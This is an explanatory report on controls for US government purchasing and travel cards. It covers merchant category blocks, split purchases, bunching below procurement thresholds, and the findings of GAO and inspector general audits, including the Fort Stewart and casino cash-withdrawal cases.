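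The workshop could add utilities to its list, but then the card would also pay the office manager's home electricity bill. It could instead make an exception for each charge, but that can take a lot of work. Under the Defense Department's purchasing-card procedures, in *14-6. Merchant Authorization Controls (MAC)*, the cardholder has to give the seller's name and address, the exact amount, a justification and an account of efforts to buy elsewhere, among other things. Once a more senior coordinator approves, the cardholder's own coordinator lifts the block, the seller submits the charge again, and the coordinator restores the block. That may be reasonable for an unusual $2,000 purchase, but for $24 of electricity the staff time probably costs more than the charge.

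### How reliable are category codes?

Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025) bases a seller's category code on the line of business with the highest annual sales. A seller with several lines can usually use that one code for everything, so a hardware shop's garden furniture counts as hardware. But Visa requires separate codes for some businesses that share a building, so a flower shop inside a hotel should have a florist's code.

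The codes also vary in detail. Increase points out that wig shops and snowmobile dealers have their own codes, while a handful of codes cover all of food service. An organisation can easily block wig shops, but would have more trouble allowing cheap lunches while blocking expensive dinners.

Payment intermediaries such as PayPal can mask the seller's name and so defeat category blocks, as the office supplier Envision Xpress warns government cardholders in its *GPC Frequently Asked Questions*. GSA's *Smart Bulletin 023* treats these payments as high-risk, especially with unknown sellers, but says they can be safe when the seller is well known. Visa requires some intermediaries to give each seller a code that fits its business, so how much information is lost depends on the arrangement.

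A list of named sellers is more precise than a category, but it also causes errors. One company may charge cards under several names, and a Ramp card can decline an allowed seller because the name on the charge differs from the one Ramp has saved.

Category blocks work best for types of seller an organisation never needs. The Defense Department's procedures list 27 category codes that the bank blocks on purchasing cards unless a senior coordinator makes an exception. They include gambling, cash machines, massage parlours and bail payments. A workshop has almost no reason to use any of these, so the block rarely stops a legitimate purchase.

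### The airman at the casino

Travel cards are harder to restrict because employees on a trip need hotels, restaurants and sometimes cash. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Government Travel Charge Card Program* (2025) describes an Air Force cardholder who used a travel card to withdraw money at two Maryland casinos in 2023.

Between April and August, the bank approved 23 of the airman's withdrawals, worth $10,633.27. It declined another nine, worth $3,567.41, because they would have exceeded the card's credit limit. On 27 June the bank declined a withdrawal of $507.49 but approved one of $267.49. On 11 July it declined three attempts, for $507.49, $407.49 and $307.49, and on 21 July it declined one more. It approved a withdrawal of $507.49 on 6 August and another the next day. The card had credit again by then, presumably because the airman had paid some of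 the bill.

The limit restricted the airman's access to cash, but it prevented less than the full $3,567.41. The three attempts on 11 July were probably for one withdrawal, and some of the other declines only delayed the airman. The bank declined the charges because of their size and would have declined a hotel bill for the same amount.

A block on gambling would probably have made no difference. Visa requires banks to give cash-machine withdrawals the code 6011, while casino bets have the code 7995. A withdrawal from a cash machine inside a casino can therefore be coded correctly and still get past a gambling block. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Cardholders Used Their Government Travel Cards for Personal Use at Casinos* (2015) had already found that category blocking "was not effective" because the improper charges its auditors examined were coded as cash machines or restaurants.

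Blocking every casino would also have stopped legitimate charges, since federal employees sometimes stay or eat at casino hotels on official trips. In the year to June 2014, defence travel cards had 24,119 charges at casinos and the companies that process their payments. The auditors judged 4,437 of these, or 18%, likely to be personal. A complete block would therefore have stopped more than four apparently legitimate charges for each likely personal one.

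An Army reservist in the 2015 audit made 83 transactions, worth $16,415, from 2011 to 2014 at a casino less than nine miles from his home. The bank declined another 90 attempts under the card's rules.

| Reason for decline | Attempts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Over the credit limit | 57 | $9,768 |
| Card deactivated | 18 | $2,530 |
| Over the daily limit on cash | 8 | $1,392 |
| Over the daily number of withdrawals | 5 | $520 |
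| Wrong PIN | 2 | $268 |

None of the 90 declines resulted from a category block. The reservist also used the declines to find out how much credit he had left. On one day in May 2013 he withdrew $204, then tried to withdraw another $204, then $184, $164 twice, $144 and $104. The bank declined the next six attempts after the first withdrawal, all within 13 minutes.

A series of declines like this is useful evidence even though no money moves. Six of the seven cardholders whose records the auditors examined closely had transactions declined. The auditors had not chosen the seven at random, so the proportion is weak evidence about cardholders in general. Still, it suggests that an organisation should send unusual declines to someone who can ask about them. Citibank offered programme coordinators a report of declined charges, but the Defense Department did not require them to read it. The airman's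 commander did not know about the casino withdrawals until the auditors brought casino cash machines to the Air Force's attention in January 2024.

A purchasing card with the Defense Department's usual blocks would have stopped the airman's first withdrawal, because those blocks cover all cash machines. The travel card had to allow cash withdrawals so that other travellers could pay for taxis and meals.

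### What did spend-management platforms add?

Spend-management platforms are software services that issue company cards and connect them to a firm's approvals and accounting. An ordinary bank card gives an employee one limit for many kinds of purchase, but these platforms let a firm divide that limit into separate budgets, each with its own rules.

A firm can use Ramp to create a fund of $200 a month for one software subscription. The fund can have its own virtual card number, work only at that supplier and expire on a chosen date. A thief who steals the number can spend at most $200 a month, and only at that supplier. With an employee's general card, a thief might be able to spend several thousand dollars at any seller that takes cards.

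Platforms also bring back some of the approval that purchasing cards removed. In Ramp's *Spend requests and spending limit increases*, an employee requests funds, states their purpose, and can spend the money once the managers chosen by the finance team approve. Revolut's *Card requests approval processes* describes a similar procedure for new cards and higher limits. Banks now offer some of the same features. U.S. Bank's *Save time & effort with approval requests* describes how cardholders can request a higher limit or a new spending category in real time.

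A company usually can't check which items were bought until it has the receipt. Ramp's *Expense Review & Approvals* lists tools for verifying receipts, reviewing personal charges and automatically flagging possible policy breaches. Software that reads itemised receipts could flag the barbecue, but only after the sale.

| Check | When it happens | If the purchase fails |
|---|---|---|
| Does a manager approve the spending? | Before the firm releases funds | The employee gets no money to spend |
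| Do the amount, date and seller fit the rules? | At authorisation | The issuer declines the charge |
| Did the seller collect the approved amount? | At settlement | The firm can dispute the difference |
| Does the receipt match the charge? | After payment | A reviewer questions the employee |
| Do the items comply with the firm's policy? | After payment | A reviewer may ask for the money back |

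A check made after one purchase can still prevent the next. According to Ramp's *Automatically lock cards and funds*, a firm can have an employee's card locked automatically when a receipt or repayment is overdue. This gives the employee a reason to send the receipt promptly. But the card locks whether the employee forgot the receipt or committed fraud, so someone who loses a $6 lunch receipt may be unable to book a hotel.

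The companies that sell these platforms say the products reduce spending as well as paperwork. Ramp's *Announcing merchant restrictions* (2021) contrasts the company's aim of cutting customers' expenses with card companies' practice of rewarding spending. This is a sales claim, and a firm's ability to block purchases doesn't show how much less it spends. Measuring the saving would require comparing similar offices with and without the controls, then subtracting the cost of staff time and of legitimate purchases that the platform declined.

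Advance approval comes closest to checking business need, because a manager can ask what the money is for before anyone spends it. But once the manager approves a request, the card enforces only the parts that the issuer can check.

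## How do cardholders get round a limit on each purchase?

A cardholder who needs to spend more than the single-purchase limit can make a split purchase. If the limit is $500 and the workshop wants $900 of shelving, the office manager can buy half on Monday and half on Tuesday. The bank approves both charges because each is under the limit.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation bans agencies from splitting a requirement worth more than the micro-purchase threshold into smaller purchases "merely to" avoid the rules for larger ones. A requirement means a need, such as shelving for one storeroom. Two $400 purchases in a week are legitimate if the second need arose after the first. Whether purchases break the ban therefore depends on what the office needed and why it bought in parts, and card records don't include that information.

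The government is rewriting its purchasing rules, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul* keeps the ban on splitting purchases in a shorter form. Agencies must not divide a requirement "merely to permit use of a specific procedure". The new text applies in the interim while the government formally proposes it, according to *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, a note by the law firm Schwabe. Auditors also treat a purchase as split when a cardholder divides it to stay under the card's own limit, even if the total is below the legal threshold.

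### Why doesn't a limit on each purchase limit spending?

Let *L* be the single-purchase limit and *n* the number of purchases. The cardholder can spend up to

*n* × *L*

and nothing in the single-purchase limit restricts *n*. With a $3,000 limit, ten purchases allow $30,000 and 400 allow $1.2 million. Halving the limit to $1,500 only means that the cardholder needs twice as many purchases to spend the same amount. Only a cumulative limit caps what each card can spend, and the total still grows with the number of cards, whether employees or AI agents hold them.

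The single-purchase limit still has some use because it stops a cardholder from buying a single expensive item, such as a $9,000 generator, unless the seller agrees to split the price into three charges. For goods that come in small units, such as shirts or printer cartridges, the buyer can get round the limit by splitting the order, which takes only a few extra minutes at the till.

### Fort Stewart's $1 million of gifts

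The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Army Needs to Identify Government Purchase Card High-Risk Transactions* (2012) describes an extreme case at Fort Stewart, an Army base in Georgia. In September 2009, the base's budget office gave the 3rd Infantry Division's retention office more than $1 million extra and told it to spend it all by 30 September, the end of the budget year. The retention office gave soldiers small gifts to support recruitment and retention. Its approving official divided the money among the division's brigades and bought as many gifts as the money allowed, without establishing that anyone needed them.

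The cardholder had a single-purchase limit of $3,000. One billing statement, for the period to 19 October, listed 405 purchases from 29 sellers. They came to $1,023,519 for more than 57,000 items, an average of $2,527 a purchase. On 28 September the cardholder bought 267 long-sleeved shirts with a unit logo from a Florida company for $2,994, and made another 20 purchases from the same company, worth $53,687. The auditors classed all 405 as split purchases because they met a single requirement to restock the gifts.

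Since all the purchases appeared on one statement, the card presumably had a monthly limit of more than $1 million, or no effective limit. A monthly limit of $50,000 would have stopped the spending after about 20 purchases.

An alternate programme coordinator identified the splits in an annual review of the account. The main coordinator told the auditors that the former head of the contracting office had instructed both coordinators to take no action and let the cardholder continue, but she had no document to prove it. Records showed similar splits in September 2010, again with year-end money.

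The office kept no record of what it had bought or who received it. Six purchases, worth $14,353, were for 835 items, including knives, fishing lures and laptop bags, that went to someone's home. The division assigned an investigator to find out why. The auditors did not report a theft, but a few suspicious deliveries are easy to overlook among 405 similar charges.

### Why do people split purchases?

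The auditors concluded that the cardholders and approving officials in their sample had ignored the rules to get what they needed or wanted for their work. The auditors did not describe the splits as theft. At Fort Stewart, the office was under pressure to spend its money before the budget year ended, after which it could no longer use the money for new needs.

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the US Army Medical Command in Europe ordered all soldiers to carry hand sanitiser. A cardholder there with a $25,000 limit on each purchase made four purchases from one seller, for $24,251, $24,300, $24,300 and $24,057. Both the cardholder and the approving official said the purchases were proper because they needed the sanitiser immediately.

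Other cardholders split purchases without knowing it. One who bought desiccant (a drying agent) in three purchases said she was new and had not realised the requests belonged to one job. Her approving official said the split must have "slipped by".

The same audit found nine split purchases in all:

| What the cardholder bought | Number of purchases | Total | Single-purchase limit |
|---|---|---|---|
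| Dress shirts for Army engineers' leaders | 2 | $4,465 | $2,500 |
| Food service items | Several | $4,883 | $3,000 |
| Desiccant | 3 | $5,996 | $3,000 |
| Printer supplies | 4 | $7,630 | $3,000 |
| Gift cards for poker tournaments | 7 | $9,669 | $5,000 |
| Library subscriptions | 11 | $23,970 | $3,000 |
| Security monitors | 2 | $35,037 | $25,000 |
| Hand sanitiser | 4 | $96,908 | $25,000 |
| Gifts at Fort Stewart | 405 | $1,023,519 | $3,000 |

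Cardholders split purchases in different ways. The cardholder who bought the dress shirts paid for the men's on one day and the women's on the next, while the food service items came from one seller on one day. The Fort Stewart cardholder used many sellers. Two cardholders in the same office can also each pay for half of a purchase, so that neither card's transactions look unusual.

A cardholder can also split the payment for something the organisation has already ordered. At Fort Eustis in Virginia, a cardholder with a $1 million limit received a $1,190,715 invoice for work on an Army vessel. She paid it in two parts, of $590,715 and $600,000, and did the same with a second invoice for $1,109,103. She and her approving official did not believe this broke the rules. After the audit, the official asked to raise her limit to $2 million.

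### How common are split purchases?

No audit gives a reliable rate of splitting for the whole federal government. The nine split purchases and two split payments made up about 10% of a sample of 112 transactions, but the auditors drew that sample from charges that software had already rated as high-risk.

Auditors at the US National Archives (NARA) tested 49 high-risk transactions out of 11,153 in fiscal year 2024 and found one purchase that had been split into two payments, according to the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025). A cardholder with a $5,000 limit had paid the same company $3,209.77 and $2,584.94, one minute apart, to truck items from two places in Los Angeles to a presidential library. In 2019, the inspector general had recommended stronger controls on splitting, but the agency had not adopted them by August 2025.

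The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general identified a much larger number, 701,000 potential split purchases in 2018, worth almost $800 million, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. That would be about 10% of the department's card transactions and 17% of its card spending. The auditors did not examine these purchases in detail, so some may not have been split.

Some audits report no split purchases. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Postal Regulatory Commission Purchase Card Expenses* (2026) covers 252 of a small agency's 588 purchases. Its summary lists missing paperwork and recurring payments that might be better as contracts, but no splits.

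### How can an auditor find split purchases?

A simple search of the card records can find many of them:

1. Group the charges that one cardholder made at one seller on the same day or on consecutive days.
2. Leave out any charge above the single-purchase limit, since someone must have authorised it separately.
3. Add up the rest, and flag the group if the total is more than the limit.

Suppose the workshop has two cardholders, the office manager and the storekeeper, each with a $500 limit. The last column below is only for the reader and does not appear in the card records.

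| Date | Cardholder | Seller | Amount | Actual need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Office manager | Hardware shop A | $480 | Half of a workbench order |
| 4 June | Office manager | Hardware shop A | $460 | The other half |
| 10 June | Office manager | Car-parts shop | $310 | Brake pads for one van |
| 11 June | Office manager | Car-parts shop | $290 | A battery for another van, which failed that morning |
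| 17 June | Office manager | Hardware shop A | $450 | Half of a shelving order |
| 17 June | Storekeeper | Hardware shop A | $430 | The other half |
| 24 June | Office manager | Hardware shop A | $490 | Half of a set of toolboxes |
| 25 June | Office manager | Hardware shop B | $470 | The other half |
| 29 June | Office manager | Car-parts shop | $440 | Tyres |
| 30 June | Office manager | Fuel pump | $70 | Fuel |

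The search flags two groups. The workbench charges total $940 and are a real split. The car-parts charges total $600, but they are a false alarm because the office manager could not have known on 10 June that a second van would need a battery. The search misses the shelving, which two cardholders bought, and the toolboxes, which came from two shops.

Relaxing the conditions catches more splits, but it can also produce more false alarms.

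| Charges grouped by | Real splits found, out of 3 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same cardholder and same seller | 1 | 1 |
| Same seller, any cardholder | 2 | 1 |
| Same cardholder, any seller | 2 | 2 |
| Any cardholder and any seller | 3 | 2 |

The last version works acceptably on ten charges, but it would flag every day of the year in an office that makes 50 purchases a day. Lengthening the time window has the same trade-off. A two-day window misses a cardholder who waits a week between purchases, while a one-month window flags anyone who regularly buys supplies from the same shop.

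Someone has to look at the paperwork to decide whether a flagged group of charges is really a split purchase. The National Archives' two trucking charges were on one invoice and one purchase request, which showed that they met a single need. Job orders and purchase requests are therefore worth keeping even when they aren't needed to pay by card.

An organisation could also run the search before it approves a charge, in the few seconds some issuers allow for a customer's own rules. This would have stopped the second half of the workbench order and also declined the battery while the van was out of service.

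### Do buyers aim just below thresholds?

Economists have looked for similar behaviour in government contracts, which are usually larger than card purchases. If buyers ignored a threshold, the number of contracts would change smoothly as their value crossed it. A large excess of contracts just below the threshold, called bunching, suggests that buyers are keeping values down on purpose.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, studied Colombia, where purchasing thresholds depend on each public body's budget and move every January with the minimum wage. They found 49,631 more purchases just below the small-purchase threshold than a smooth pattern would produce. These excess purchases made up 86% of all purchases within 5% below the threshold. The bunching moved with the threshold each year, so a preference for round numbers cannot explain most of it. Above a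 higher threshold, most other contracts need an open tender, but consulting contracts follow the same procedure whatever their value, and they showed no bunching there.

Studies elsewhere also found contracts bunched just below thresholds. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found this mainly in construction and services, after a reform let public bodies preselect possible contractors below new thresholds. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found it in Italian public works. The behaviour may be concentrated in some offices, since *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement* (Tas, 2023) found a high probability of bunching at 10–13% of the authorities examined. In the Philippines, *Recurrent losers* (2026) found that in the markets with the most interconnected signs of sham bidding, 20% of contracts had budgets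 up to 5% below an approval threshold, compared with 10% in markets without such signs.

Contracts can bunch just below a threshold even if buyers don't split their purchases. A buyer with a $10,500 contract and a $10,000 threshold can order a little less or write down a lower estimate. That moves one contract from just above the threshold to just below it, whereas splitting a $19,000 contract in half removes one from well above the threshold and adds two just below it.

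Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, used this difference to study national agencies in Colombia. They concluded that buyers mostly reduced the value of contracts at the lower threshold, and that splitting seemed more common at the higher one. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño also found little splitting at the lower threshold. Purchases just below it were no more likely than others to have a similar purchase by the same body within 45 days, although they were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier. At the higher threshold, their results point away from splitting, unlike Ivars and Olave Cruz's, because contracts missing from just above it could account for 80% of the excess below.

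Avoiding a threshold can be expensive when it reduces competition. Colombian contracts that buyers kept just below the higher threshold attracted an average of 3.5 bidders and got discounts of 4.6%, compared with 7.0 bidders and 8.7% for contracts just above it. Buyers choose which contracts to keep below the threshold, so differences in procedure may not explain the whole gap. Ivars and Olave Cruz found almost no harm from avoiding the lower threshold.

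### Does a higher threshold put an end to splitting?

One remedy is to raise the threshold, so that staff can legally buy in one transaction what they used to split into several. The US micro-purchase threshold has risen sixfold since 1994, according to the government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT*.

| In force from | Micro-purchase threshold | Fewest parts needed to split a $20,000 purchase |
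|---|---|---|
| 15 December 1994 | $2,500 | 8 |
| 28 September 2006 | $3,000 | 7 |
| 1 October 2015 | $3,500 | 6 |
| 31 August 2020 | $10,000 | 2 |
| 1 October 2025 | $15,000 | 2 |

*Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), the Federal Register notice of the latest increase, describes it as an adjustment for inflation. The government's contract database recorded an average of 562,324 awards a year of up to $10,000 in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and another 49,321 between $10,000 and $15,000. The change therefore increases the number of recorded awards under the simpler rules by about 9%. Many commenters on the proposal wanted Congress to raise the threshold to $25,000.

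The Army's nine split purchases give a rough test of whether a higher limit would help. Five came to less than $10,000 each, so a cardholder with a $15,000 limit could have made each without splitting it. But those five totaled $32,643, less than 3% of the $1.2 million spent on all nine. The other four would have exceeded even the current threshold. With a $25,000 limit, the library subscriptions would also have fit in one purchase.

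Raising the threshold also makes larger purchases easier to split. To buy $20,000 of furniture under the 2006 threshold, a cardholder needed at least seven charges, which an approving official might well notice, but now two are enough. In Ivars and Olave Cruz's economic model, splitting also increases when a threshold rises.

In 2024, Chile abolished one purchasing threshold, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no bunching there in 2025–26. Chile also raised the ceiling for a simpler direct purchasing procedure from 30 to 100 tax units (about $2,100 to $7,000). Tenders in that range fell by 82%, from 4,775 a month to 837, as buyers switched to the direct procedure. A higher threshold can therefore reduce rule-breaking by removing the requirement to seek competing bids, but whether that saves money depends on how much competition saved on purchases of that size.

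Raising the legal threshold doesn't stop cardholders from splitting purchases to stay under a card's own limit. The National Archives' trucking charges came to $5,794.71 when the micro-purchase threshold was already $10,000. The cardholder could have paid in one transaction if the agency had set the card's limit at $6,000.

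## What have audits of United States government cards found?

Auditors of US government cards have found missing records far more often than proven fraud. The broadest evidence comes from two GAO audits, published in 2008 and 2017, which tested random samples of purchases from across the government. Inspectors general, who audit their own agencies, have looked more closely at individual programmes.

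### GAO's 2008 audit

For its 2008 audit, GAO drew two random samples of 96 purchases each from the year ending in June 2006. The first came from more than 16 million purchases over $50, worth almost $14 billion in total, and the second from the about 600,000 purchases above the micro-purchase threshold, which was then $2,500.

For each purchase, the auditors asked agencies to prove authorisation, meaning that someone other than the cardholder had approved it, and independent receipt, meaning that someone other than the cardholder had taken delivery. An email or a purchase request was enough to prove authorisation, and anyone else's initials on the invoice or packing slip were enough to prove receipt. For larger purchases, the auditors also looked for approval in advance and for competing quotes, or a written reason for not seeking quotes.

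| Result | Purchases over $50 | Purchases over $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| No proper authorisation | 15% (8–23%) | 35% (26–45%) |
| No independent receipt | 34% (25–44%) | 30% (21–39%) |
| Failed at least one check | 41% (31–51%) | 48% (38–58%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and they are wide because 96 purchases is a small sample. Some purchases failed both checks, so the first two rows add up to more than the third.

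Larger purchases failed the authorisation test more often, at least partly because the test was stricter for them. Of the 34 that failed, ten had no evidence of competition. At the Department of Homeland Security, an official who wanted three computers had already chosen a seller. The cardholder asked the official for two "higher priced" quotes from other sellers, so that the chosen seller would look cheapest.

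GAO also tried to trace 1,058 items that cardholders had bought, such as laptops, cameras and iPods. It asked agencies for photographs showing the serial numbers, and counted an item as lost or stolen if the agency could not find it, sent no photograph or sent one with the wrong number. Agencies could not account for 458 of the items, which had cost more than $1.8 million.

That 43% applies only to the items the auditors traced, not to all government property. Card data rarely identified equipment, so the auditors traced items they found in purchases they were already examining. More than half of the missing items came from one case, in which the Army could not account for 16 server systems. These consisted of 256 items and had cost more than $1.5 million. Without them, 202 of the remaining 802 items were missing, or 25%.

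Small, portable goods were easy to lose track of. A Navy cardholder spent $2,200 at a computer shop on 19 items, including five iPods and two monitors, and the Navy later found only one of them, a printer. The unit did not require staff to track such items, and everyone involved in the purchase had since transferred.

### What does a failed check mean?

A purchase fails a check when the agency cannot show that the control worked. For example, if the storekeeper inspects the drill the office manager bought but nobody asks him to sign for it, the purchase fails even though the workshop has the drill. The purchase would pass if the office manager took the drill home and persuaded the storekeeper to sign for it anyway.

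The 41% is therefore not a fraud rate, and GAO did not design the audit to estimate one. The sample of 96 would also have been too small. If 3% of the 16 million purchases a year were fraudulent, there would be 480,000 fraudulent purchases a year, but a sample of 96 would still have about a one-in-20 chance of including none of them.

GSA objected that some of the purchases GAO had failed were appropriate, even though nobody had authorised them. GAO replied that it was testing the control, and that without authorisation an agency cannot be confident a purchase was for official purposes. GSA was right that an unauthorised purchase may be appropriate, but GAO had not presented its failure rate as a measure of bad purchases. Missing records matter because without them a later reviewer cannot tell an honest purchase from a theft.

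GAO wanted GSA to remind agencies to document independent receipt, and suggested requiring it only for purchases above some minimum amount. GSA refused, saying this was the agencies' responsibility.

### Cases that routine reviews missed

GAO found its worst cases mainly by searching the card data for suspicious patterns, such as sellers of personal goods or many payments to one person. It then asked for the paperwork on more than 550 purchases. These cases show what could get past the controls, but not how often it happened.

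The largest case was at the Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture. From October 2000 to September 2006, a purchasing agent embezzled more than $642,000 from the national firefighting budget. She used convenience cheques, which are drawn on a purchasing card account and meant for sellers that do not take cards. She wrote about 180 of them to her live-in boyfriend, with whom she shared a bank account, and the money went on gambling, car loans and mortgage payments. The agency noticed nothing until a whistleblower contacted its inspector general in 2006. A court sentenced her to 21 months in prison and ordered her to repay the money.

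She was also a programme coordinator, a job meant to catch this kind of fraud. A random audit would almost certainly have missed her too. She wrote about 30 cheques a year, and the chance of finding even one of them in a sample of 96 from 16 million purchases is less than one in 5,000. Yet the loss equalled the savings from about 9,200 card purchases, even at GSA's generous estimate of $70 saved on each.

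A postmaster's fraud was much smaller but should have been easier to spot. Between April 2004 and October 2006, he charged more than $1,100 in subscriptions to two internet dating services. These were the only charges on his statements during the period GAO examined, and the Postal Service approved and paid every one. He later repaid the money. An auditor who checked only for approvals would have found them, so a complete file doesn't prove that a purchase was honest.

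Slow reviews can also make a loss permanent. A tyre subcontractor made 91 improper charges, totalling $115,000, to a Forest Service card, and neither the cardholder nor the approving official noticed for nine months. The bank accepted disputes only within 60 days, so the cardholder could recover just $39,000.

### Were earlier audits worse?

In 1996, GAO found no sign of growing abuse, but its audits of individual agencies a few years later were much more critical. The table compares their results on the two checks with the government-wide figures from 2008.

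| Audited | Report | No proper authorisation | No independent receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, five sites | 2002 | 25–69% | 55–87% |
| Navy, four sites | 2002 | 80–98% | 58–67% |
| Air Force, four sites | 2002 | 69–87% | 53–68% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 2006 | 45% | 63% |
| Whole government | 2008 | 15% | 34% |

GAO said it could not conclude that these results show a steady improvement. The military figures are the lowest and highest results from a handful of sites, not estimates for a whole service. Homeland Security's results were far worse than the government-wide results from less than two years later, which suggests that differences between agencies explain part of the gap.

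Some improvement is still likely. The Defense Department had tightened its controls after the 2002 audits. In 2005 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies' spending, issued minimum requirements for card programmes. Agencies also cancelled many cards, and the number of purchasing card accounts fell from 670,000 in 2000 to 300,000 in 2006.

The Congressional Research Service reports that other auditors found similar weaknesses. At the Department of Education, approving officials had not approved an estimated 37% of monthly statements. About 20% of cardholders at Homeland Security had bought nothing for more than a year, so their cards added risk without being useful. Some cardholders in the veterans' health service had credit limits up to 11 times what they usually spent.

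### The 2012 Charge Card Act

Congress responded with the Government Charge Card Abuse Prevention Act of 2012, which drew on GAO's recommendations. The Congressional Research Service lists 13 safeguards that civilian agencies must have. Among other things, agencies must:

- give every cardholder an approving official, who cannot be the cardholder
- make both of them responsible for checking statements against receipts
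- review from time to time whether each cardholder still needs a card
- train cardholders and the officials who supervise them
- cancel a card as soon as its holder leaves
- recover the cost of bad purchases, if necessary from the employee's pay.

The Act leaves each agency to decide how many cards to issue and what limits to set. It requires penalties for misuse, up to dismissal. Inspectors general must assess the risk of misuse periodically and audit purchases where necessary. An agency that spends more than $10 million a year on purchasing cards must report employees' violations to OMB twice a year, jointly with its inspector general.

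None of the 13 safeguards requires a second person to receive the goods, although that was the check that failed most often in GAO's main sample in 2008. OMB had told agencies in 2009 to have a policy on documenting independent receipt "when appropriate". The Act also gave the Defense Department, one of the largest users of the cards, separate rules and exempted it from the violation reports.

### GAO's 2017 audit

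GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) examined a random sample of 300 micro-purchases from fiscal year 2014, when the threshold was $3,000. The auditors took 100 from the Defense Department, 100 from the Department of Veterans Affairs and 100 from other agencies, so they could report separately on the two departments that spent the most.

GAO looked for three documents: an itemised receipt, a written request or advance approval, and the approving official's sign-off after the purchase. An estimated 22% of purchases lacked at least one of them, with a margin of error of five percentage points. The receipt was missing or inadequate for 6%, the request or advance approval for 12%, and the sign-off for 11%. Several approving officials had signed only after GAO asked to see their approval.

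Incomplete records did not always mean weak control. Of the 60 sampled purchases with incomplete records, 11 were on cards that staff could use only for public transport fares, up to their monthly allowance. These cards had no formal sign-off, but their limits meant that little could be stolen. At Veterans Affairs, only 13% of purchases had incomplete records, perhaps because its software tracks each purchase from order to approval.

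The auditors judged only five of the 300 purchases improper, which after weighting gave an estimate of 2% of all micro-purchases. One was a $2 charge that an official had approved by mistake, one was a split purchase, and one was for uniform items that the requester, not the cardholder, had bought. None of these three was for personal use. The agencies had no documents for the other two, so the auditors could not tell what had happened.

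GAO also picked out 20 suspicious purchases, and all of them turned out to be proper. They included doughnuts for a Coast Guard vessel whose meal plan listed them, and wigs that a doctor had requested for a patient at a veterans' hospital. The housing department paid contract housing inspectors through card accounts that it controlled. The inspectors appeared to be paying themselves because the cardholders' names matched the sellers'.

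This is good evidence that obvious fraud was uncommon in small purchases, but it doesn't rule out a substantial amount. If the 300 purchases are treated as a simple random sample, finding no fraud among the 298 with documents is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 170,000 of the 17 million purchases a year. The 20 targeted purchases add little evidence, because even if one in ten purchases of that kind were improper, there would be a 12% chance of picking 20 good ones.

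It is hard to say how much had changed since 2008, because the two audits asked different questions.

| | 2008 audit | 2017 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases sampled | Over $50, with a second sample over $2,500 | Up to $3,000 |
| Sample size | 96 in each | 300 |
| Approval test | Evidence of authorisation (15% failed) | Receipt, request and sign-off (22% lacked at least one) |
| Independent receipt | Tested on every purchase (34% failed) | Tested only where the agency required it (28% failed) |
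| Suspicious purchases examined | More than 550 | 20 |

The apparent modest improvement in the results for independent receipt may not be real. The likely ranges, 25–44% in 2008 and 21–35% in 2017, overlap, and the later test did not count purchases that an agency allowed the cardholder to receive alone.

GAO left the Department of the Interior out of its government-wide figure because the department let cardholders make most small purchases without a written request or advance approval. Interior could not provide this paperwork for 17 of the 21 purchases that GAO sampled there. GAO recommended that the department start requiring it, but Interior declined, saying that this would cost more than it saved, according to the online summary of GAO's *Government Purchase Cards*. Neither side had measured whether the extra paperwork was worthwhile, since GAO did not show any theft by cardholders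 and Interior did not have to prove their honesty.

A joint review by inspectors general at 20 agencies, published in 2018, also found few frauds but many broken rules. They examined 1,255 purchases that looked risky, so their percentages don't apply to purchases in general. In almost 20% of the purchases they examined, cardholders used an ordinary seller when they should have used a designated one. One cardholder paid $64.49 for batteries that the designated supplier sold for $11.42. At the Environmental Protection Agency, 20 purchases went through at sellers that the agency had blocked.

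### Pandemic purchases at the Defense Department

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Defense Department let its cardholders make pandemic-related purchases of up to $20,000 each in the United States and $35,000 abroad, instead of the usual $10,000. Cardholders had to mark these purchases with a special code so that officials could review them afterwards.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Use of the Government Purchase Card* (2024) examined 127 of the 110,525 purchases recorded as pandemic spending between March 2020 and January 2022. Of the 127, 45 (35%) lacked a required document and 33 (26%) were unrelated to the pandemic.

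The auditors estimated that 52% of all 110,525 purchases lacked full records and 39% were unrelated to the pandemic. These estimates are higher than the rates in the sample because they correct for the auditors having sampled some groups of purchases more heavily than others. Each problem affected a little over a fifth of the $242.6 million spent, which suggests that both were more common in smaller purchases.

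The sampled purchases that were unrelated to the pandemic still appeared to be for the department's work, and many had been given the pandemic code by mistake. An Army cardholder paid a plumber $2,394.20 to investigate a sinkhole. Navy staff used the code for $23,400 of cybersecurity courses because an official thought it applied to every purchase made during the pandemic. A school run by the department used it for $76.10 of paint for art classes.

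Full documentation was missing for 14% of the sampled Navy purchases, 21% of the Army's and 74% of the Air Force's. The Air Force's programme manager said that cardholders needed advance approval but did not need to document it. Without a record of approval, an auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved a purchase.

The department's rules also required a follow-up review of each pandemic purchase within 60 days. Defense had raised the limits applied at the time of purchase and relied on these later reviews to catch mistakes, but only three of the ten organisations that the auditors asked could show that they had done them. The Army said it had been confused about the requirement, while two groups of Navy officials each said the other was responsible.

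The department's purchasing office accepted that $52 million of spending lacked proper records. Some of it was also among the $53.2 million of purchases unrelated to the pandemic. The office disputed the auditors' decision to question the $53.2 million because the department had needed the goods, which is a fair objection to treating the whole sum as lost.

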